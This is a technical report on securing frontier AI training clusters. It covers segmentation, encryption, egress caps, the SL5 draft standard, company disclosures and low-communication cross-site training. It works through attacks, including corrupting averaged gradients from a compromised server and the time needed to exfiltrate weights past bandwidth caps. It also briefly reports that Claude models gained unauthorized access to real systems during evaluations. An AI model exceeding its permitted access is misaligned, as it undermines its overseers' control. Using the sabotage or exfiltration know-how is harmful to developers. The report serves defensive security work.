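That makes 33 of the 511 other servers, so a segment could block the remaining 478. The 31 servers with the same layers would give an intruder no new weights. To collect the whole model, the intruder would have to take over 15 more servers, moving through the pipeline one neighbor at a time. Without inner segments, the intruder could attack all 15 directly. Segmentation therefore slows the theft and gives the operator more chances to notice it, though the theft is still possible.

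Expert parallelism leaves fewer connections to block, because each server must reach every other server in its all-to-all group. With 64 GPUs, each server must reach seven others, and the eight servers together hold the whole model.

Lost throughput is a weak objection to segments of this kind, since tests on Slingshot found no measurable delay from separating networks with tags. The greater risk is a mistake in the rules, because blocking one legitimate connection makes the whole job wait. Operators would have to update the rules whenever a job restarts on different machines or a spare server replaces a broken one.

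A simpler measure is to protect the connections over which servers receive commands. These connections are used mainly for setup and coordination, so operators can run them over the frontend network and require a password or certificate. A compromised server could still exchange gradients with its partners but could less easily make them run its code. These checks would not stop it from exploiting a flaw in the RDMA connections.

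### When one job fills the cluster

A job boundary confines an intruder only if the job is much smaller than the cluster. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs runs 100 equal jobs, an intruder in one job can reach 1% of the machines. If a single frontier training run fills the cluster, the intruder can reach all of them, and the job boundary is the same as the outer boundary of the computing zone.

A boundary around each job still helps against theft of the model's weights. Stolen weights have to leave through another zone, such as data storage or management, and operators can check traffic there without slowing the collectives. That is a good reason to concentrate checks at the boundary. Checking outbound traffic doesn't protect the run against sabotage, though, because an intruder can ruin the model without sending anything out.

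Large jobs also replace servers while they run. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures in AI data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly. At one replacement a day, 90 new servers join a 90-day run, and each becomes a trusted member. The boundary's protection therefore depends on how well these replacements are inspected.

Malicious code can also remain on a server from one job to the next. Guo and Tomlinson warn that code hidden in the firmware that starts a server can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. If that server later joins a more sensitive job, the network will treat it as a legitimate member. NIST therefore recommends checking firmware, resetting GPUs and rebooting servers between jobs, while monitoring how long this takes.

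### Taps and hostile switches inside the boundary

No network boundary stops someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch between two machines in the same job. The private network that NIST suggests doesn't help here, because private addresses keep outsiders from sending packets to the machines but don't encrypt the traffic.

Operators can answer that taps require physical access and that guards, locks and cameras are cheaper than encryption. This is reasonable in a building that the developer controls, but less convincing in a rented data center and weaker still when a run spans several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers with dedicated optical fiber to train a model across them (Guo and Tomlinson), and guards can't watch every meter of such a cable. To defend against attackers with the resources of a state, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,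 2026) calls for encryption even between accelerators.

Slowdown is also a poor reason to leave the links between servers unencrypted if the network cards have encryption circuits, because the estimated slowdown was only about 0.2%. It is a stronger reason to avoid confidential mode, but developers who trust the operator don't need that mode for these links.

### Corrupted gradients

One compromised server can damage a model without reading anything from its partners. Suppose four copies of a model calculate the gradients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for one parameter. The average is 0.2. If an intruder controls the last copy and sends −1.4 instead, the average becomes

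(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 1.4) ÷ 4 = −0.2,

and all four copies move the parameter in the wrong direction.

Ordinary network checks inside the job would not catch this attack, because the packet comes from a permitted machine, goes to a permitted partner and has the right size. If the traffic is encrypted, the packet's tag is valid too, because the compromised server created it. Limiting which servers can communicate doesn't help either, since the all-reduce spreads the wrong total to every copy of the model.

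The remedy has to be in the training program. Looking for unusually large gradients would expose a crude attack like the one above, but in a ring all-reduce, most contributions arrive already added to others. An intruder could also make many small changes instead of one large one. A stronger check gives the same training examples to a second server and compares the results. Repeating 1% of the work, chosen at random, takes about 1% more computation. If an intruder corrupts 100 contributions, the chance of checking at least one of them is

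1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

This works only if the server can't tell which work will be repeated, and if the comparison tolerates the small rounding differences that are normal between GPUs. Subtle changes could go undetected among those differences.

Developers have another reason to run such checks. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. They cite Google's combination of software checks, hardware screening and redundancy as a defense. Because these methods are designed to find accidental faults, they will catch some sabotage but miss some that is designed to avoid detection.

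### Whoever draws the boundary

A program decides which machines belong to each job. On many supercomputers that program is the scheduler, and on InfiniBand it is the subnet manager. According to Kubernetes, NVIDIA's ComputeDomains use a central controller, which sets up the NVLink service for each new domain. An intruder who takes over one of these programs can add a hostile server to a job or remove the boundary.

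The management network is also a way around the boundary. Servers have a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart them and install firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system. Because these controllers connect to the management zone, an intruder there may be able to reach the servers of every job.

Smaller segments would not solve this problem, because they need the same managers, which would have just as much power and more rules to maintain. Either approach therefore requires protecting the management network.

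Encryption can help if one system assigns machines to segments and a separate system hands out keys. The second system can verify a server's identity and firmware before it releases a key. An intruder who controls only the first system could then add a machine to the segment, but that machine couldn't decrypt the job's traffic. This protection is lost if the same manager controls both systems.

### When the argument holds

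Encryption and inner segmentation protect against different attackers, so rejecting one is not a reason to reject the other.

| Threat | Job boundary alone | Encryption inside the job adds | Segments inside the job add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Blocks direct access | A second barrier if the boundary fails | Little |
| Tapped cable or hostile switch | No protection | Secrecy and detection of changes | Nothing |
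| Dishonest operator | No protection | Protection in confidential mode | Nothing |
| Compromised member stealing weights | Confines it to the job | Almost nothing, because it has the keys | Slower spread, if the model is split between servers |
| Compromised member corrupting gradients | Keeps other jobs safe | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Malicious code in the shared training program | Confines it to the job | Nothing | Almost nothing |

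The last row gives the strongest argument for the job boundary. Guo and Tomlinson note that in December 2022 attackers distributed a malicious package posing as a component of PyTorch. If such code gets into a training program, every server in the job runs it from the start, so segments inside the job have no uncompromised machines to protect.

A boundary around each job is enough against other tenants, provided that the management systems are secure. It is also about as good as finer segmentation against sabotage of the gradients, and against theft of the weights when every server handles the whole model. It is not enough against taps, hostile switches or a dishonest operator. It is also not enough against a single compromised server when the model is split across many, because the intruder could still reach most of the weights from there. In that case, the first things to add are separate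 access rights for each part of a checkpoint and authentication for the connections that carry commands, since neither adds anything to the path of the collectives.

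## How do developers trade throughput against containment?

Checks at the outer edge of a training cluster hardly slow a run that stays entirely inside it, because the collective operations never cross that edge. A developer can therefore make the edge very strict, even limiting outbound data to a very low rate. Throughput and containment start to conflict when a run outgrows one building and gradients have to cross the edge.

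### RAND's five levels

Developers and standards writers often describe a defense's strength using a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* examined 38 ways to attack a model's weights and set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
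| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who leads a task force on SL5, the highest security level, informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. That estimate is now a year and a half old. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5.

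### The SL5 draft standard

The most demanding public design is the task force's draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network but can span several sites. The inner zone, made up of "Weight Enclaves", holds every system that works directly with a protected model's weights, including training and inference systems. Only signed and approved code runs in the enclaves. Researchers and their experiments stay in the outer zone.

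Four rules govern the data in an enclave:

- Each enclave is in a single facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.
- Hardware limits how many bytes per second can leave.
- Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks that staff carry.
- The chips encrypt everything they send one another, including over NVLink.

Links between sites in the outer zone need at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area also needs physically protected cables, even if it is encrypted.

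NIST's July 2026 draft instead divides a data center into zones by function. Guo and Tomlinson note that the draft's storage zone may share AI models with outside parties, which the SL5 design would not allow for a protected model.

The SL5 draft sets no number for the egress cap, and its communications controls give no figures for throughput or delay. Organizations are supposed to choose a cap that suits the size of their model and the attackers they expect. Appendix A lists the threshold as an open question, along with whether suitable chips will be available in time and how to provide backups for encryption devices that "fail closed", meaning that they stop all traffic on their link when they break.

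Inside one building, encryption between chips is the security measure most likely to slow a training run. In published tests on eight Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode reduced training throughput by 10–30%. SL5 requires the chip, rather than the server's CPU, to control access to the chip's memory and to lock the server out before decrypting incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected area for this, so the measured losses are for a weaker design than SL5 requires. A chip built for SL5 could be faster or slower.

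### How an egress cap protects the weights

An egress cap takes advantage of the size of a model. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ cap.

If outbound traffic is capped at 10 MB/s, a figure chosen only for illustration, copying out 1 TB of weights takes 28 hours. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 56 hours. The operator has that long to notice the theft, and the cap applies even if every alarm fails.

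A thief could shorten the time by compressing the weights. At four bits per parameter, the model takes 500 GB and can be copied out in 14 hours, so an operator should base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful. The cap also doesn't protect small secrets. Thiergart warned that a valuable training method can be a couple of lines of code, which a thief could copy out in a fraction of a second.

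The cap also limits legitimate output. At about four bytes of text per token, 10 MB/s allows 2.5 million tokens a second, which is ample for a research team but could be too little for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or shrinking the output by removing the model's reasoning text and sending only summaries of results.

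A cap on outbound traffic is easiest to accommodate when a training run stays in one facility. The gradients, activations and checkpoints never leave, so the cap doesn't slow the collective operations, and the logs and measurements that do leave are small.

### What Anthropic does and what it plans

Anthropic has described its egress limits more openly than most developers. It introduced them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, along with more than 100 other controls, and called them "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest. It hoped to eventually lower the limits enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

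In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again listed egress limits, which it said make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also listed network segmentation between environments of different sensitivity. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report has the same kinds of controls, but with redacted caveats on six of the ten controls. The public version doesn't identify the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limit has exceptions.

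Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. In addition to the cap on how fast data can leave, the default block restricts where it can go.

Network segmentation and encryption both depend on correct settings. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense for such tests. The incidents did not involve its training clusters, but a wrong setting could expose those too.

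These measures are not meant to reach SL5. Anthropic's published threat model for them excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with new attack methods. According to ai.rud.is, the company says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

Anthropic's plans for complete isolation have changed several times. In 2025, it wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 it was considering a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a separate study of using confidential computing throughout model development. It chose the mock-up, along with a project to verify which weights produced a given output. By May, it doubted that it could make isolated networks work within the next year or two.

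In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The update gives no results from the productivity tests and no date for isolated training.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft disclose

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* outlined the security of its research supercomputers. Swipe Insight's summary, *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, lists network controls that allow outbound traffic only to predefined targets, and a requirement that several people approve access. These measures were in use at the time, but the description is now old.

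OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from 2024, calls on the industry to develop six measures, two of which would affect training directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, weights should stay encrypted until loaded onto an authorized GPU, and AI systems should be able to run offline. In a later statement on sites in partner countries, OpenAI promised tightly controlled access and reviews before it deploys new models there.

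OpenAI has also described its training network protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection, which runs on 800 Gb/s network cards and spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. OpenAI uses it on its largest GB200 supercomputers, including those in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater site. The company highlights faster recovery from failures and simpler network control. The protocol extends RoCE, which does not encrypt traffic by itself, so any encryption would have to come from another layer.

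Google and Microsoft publish rules for traffic between their data centers. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its cloud service, MACsec encrypts customer traffic between data centers by default, at line rate with no measurable increase in delay. Google encrypts data that leaves the physical boundaries it controls, and developed PSP partly for this purpose. These rules cover cloud traffic in general, so they are weaker evidence about the dedicated links that a training run might use.

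| Company | Stated practice | Plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Egress limits, outbound traffic blocked by default, segmentation | Isolated inference |
| OpenAI | Outbound traffic only to predefined targets (2024) | Weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, offline operation |
| Google and Microsoft | Encryption between data centers | |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the rate of an egress limit or says how much training throughput it has given up for security, but both discuss staff time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Thiergart argued that strict government-style separation of information would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would move to the desert to work next to a data center. For a run in one building, these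 effects on staff are probably larger obstacles to isolation than slower collectives.

### When a run spans two sites

Inam and colleagues cite limits on power, cooling and computing density as reasons to train across several data centers. The simplest method is data parallelism, with a full copy of the model at each site.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and an update takes 10 seconds. Each site has 2 TB of gradients to share. In a ring of two, the formula 2(n−1)/n × M gives exactly M, so each site sends 2 TB per update. That requires

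2 TB ÷ 10 s = 200 GB/s,

which is 20,000 times a cap of 10 MB/s.

Distance and encryption are smaller problems than the cap. Light takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 km through fiber, so the two rounds of the ring add 10 ms to a 10-second update. RoCE was not designed for long-distance links, and ordinary routing can take several seconds to recover from a broken link (Inam et al.), a large part of a 10-second update. Better equipment and more fiber can reduce these problems, but faster links don't help if the cap stays the same.

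The same conflict arises with any model size and any cap. If each site sends E bytes every T seconds, the cap must be at least E ÷ T. A thief who could use all of that bandwidth would need

W ÷ (E ÷ T) = T × W/E

seconds to steal weights of W bytes. When the exchange is as large as the weights, W/E is 1 and the answer is simply T. Sites can therefore exchange full-size updates only about as often as the weights could be stolen. If the operator wants a theft to take a month, the sites can exchange updates once a month.

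In practice, a thief would have to share the link with the training traffic. Using a tenth of the bandwidth would make the theft take ten times as long, and using much more would delay the updates and attract attention. The SL5 draft recommends keeping accounts of outgoing bandwidth for reasons like this, but the accounts help only if the thief can't disguise the stolen data as an update. The updates are also sensitive, because anyone who had an early copy of the weights and all later updates could reconstruct the final model.

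Thiergart and colleagues don't let an operator exempt the link from the cap, even if both ends are secure and the data between them is encrypted. They list as an open question whether a long-distance link can withstand a nation-state even with several encryption devices in series. If it can't, they write, the rule on physical media would "significantly constrain or preclude" training across sites. A developer worried mainly about taps can reasonably rely on the encryption. It helps much less against an intruder inside one enclave, who could send the weights through the encryption devices like any other data, but would still need a way to get them out at the other end.

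### Exchanging updates less often

Training can adapt by exchanging less data. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for several hundred steps. Its GPUs still run all their usual collectives, but only inside the site.
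3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is as large as the model.
4. The sites average their differences in an all-reduce.
5. Each site applies the average to the old starting weights, along with some momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. All sites now have the same weights again and start the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.80 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. With a full-size step and no momentum, both sites would continue from 0.85.

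Ordinary data parallelism averages gradients across copies of the model at every step. DiLoCo trains the copies separately for a while and then averages the results. This works because all the copies start from the same point and train on similar text, so their changes are mostly consistent.

In the main test, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data reached 15.30. A single worker that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

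Later work made the exchanges smaller and tested larger models. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) sends the model one part at a time, using four bits per number, and continues training while a part is in transit. Quality stayed close to that of ordinary data parallelism on models with up to 4 billion parameters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that splitting a run among more copies makes the result worse, but that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

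SparseLoCo (Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and sends only the largest 1–3% of the differences, using two bits for each. Each site adds the rest to a later round. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used this method over the internet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model is still only about a fourteenth the size of the trillion-parameter example.

The table shows these methods applied to the two sites above. For the last row, we assume that a site sends 2% of the differences and needs 14 bits for each, including the bits that give its position in the model.

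| Method | Each site sends | Rate needed | Multiple of a 10 MB/s cap | Time to steal 2 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 TB | 200 GB/s | 20,000 | 10 seconds |
| Every 500 steps | 2 TB | 400 MB/s | 40 | 83 minutes |
| Every 500 steps, four bits | 500 GB | 100 MB/s | 10 | 5.6 hours |
| Every 500 steps, 2% of the differences | 35 GB | 7 MB/s | 0.7 | 79 hours |

Waiting 500 steps between updates is not enough by itself, since the sites would still need 40 times the bandwidth the cap allows. Only the last method fits under the cap. Its advantage comes from W/E, because its update is 57 times smaller than the weights. A thief can also compress the weights, but not as much. A model still works fairly well at four bits per parameter, but discarding 98% of its weights would ruin it. At 7 MB/s, the four-bit copy would take 20 hours to steal.

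Whether 20 hours is long enough depends on how quickly the operator would notice the theft. If stealing the full 2 TB has to take 100 days, the operator must cap transfers at 0.23 MB/s, and one 35 GB update takes 42 hours. The sites would then train alone for about 15,000 steps at a time, far more than the 1,000 steps that did little harm in the original DiLoCo tests.

The rates in the table also assume that each transfer continues throughout the next 500 steps. With the original DiLoCo, the sites wait for the exchange to finish, so the run would take twice as long if each transfer took as long as the 500 steps. *Eager Updates for Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) describes a way to avoid this wait. Each site uses its own latest difference as a stand-in until the others arrive, and the quality is competitive with the original method when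 bandwidth is low. No test has combined an overlap this long with exchanging 2% of the differences and training a trillion parameters, so the loss in quality at that scale is unknown.

Because DiLoCo trains a full copy of the model at every site, adding a second site also gives a thief another place to steal the whole model.

### Why the all-to-all can't wait

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between complete copies of a model. It can postpone that traffic because a gradient is still useful when it arrives late. But in a mixture-of-experts layer, a token can't reach the next layer until its expert has processed it. If that expert is at another site, the token has to travel there and back during the same pass.

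Suppose a group of 64 GPUs is split evenly between two sites, and each GPU has 50 MB of activations to distribute. Half of that goes to the other site, so each site sends

32 × 25 MB = 800 MB

per all-to-all. A model with 60 such layers needs 240 all-to-alls for a forward and backward pass, or 192 GB. At 10 MB/s, this one pass would take more than five hours. Even with unlimited bandwidth, a distance of 1,000 km would add 1.2 seconds to the pass. Compressing the activations would help a little, but the sites can't skip 499 exchanges out of 500. The same is true of the all-reduces in tensor parallelism.

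Developers can still train a mixture-of-experts model with DiLoCo if every site holds all the experts. The all-to-alls then stay inside each site, and only the updates cross between sites. But these models do little computation for their size, while the update includes every expert. With the same number of tokens and GPUs, a mixture-of-experts model takes less time to finish 500 steps than a dense model with as many parameters, so it needs to send an equally large update sooner.

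### Carrying the updates on disks

The SL5 draft proposes physical media for moving more data than the cap allows. A courier who carries 2 TB between the sites once a day moves an average of 23 MB/s, more than twice the example cap, and a case with 100 TB of disks would average more than 1 GB/s. To steal data by this route, a thief who has broken into the network must also get past the people who handle the disks.

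The drawback is the long wait between exchanges. At 10 seconds per step, a day is 8,640 steps. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under their rules, and they offer daily exchanges by disk during reinforcement learning only as a speculative example. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, suits daily exchanges better than ordinary training does because the model has to generate long answers before each update. At ten minutes per step, a day is only 144 steps, well within the range that DiLoCo has handled on small models.
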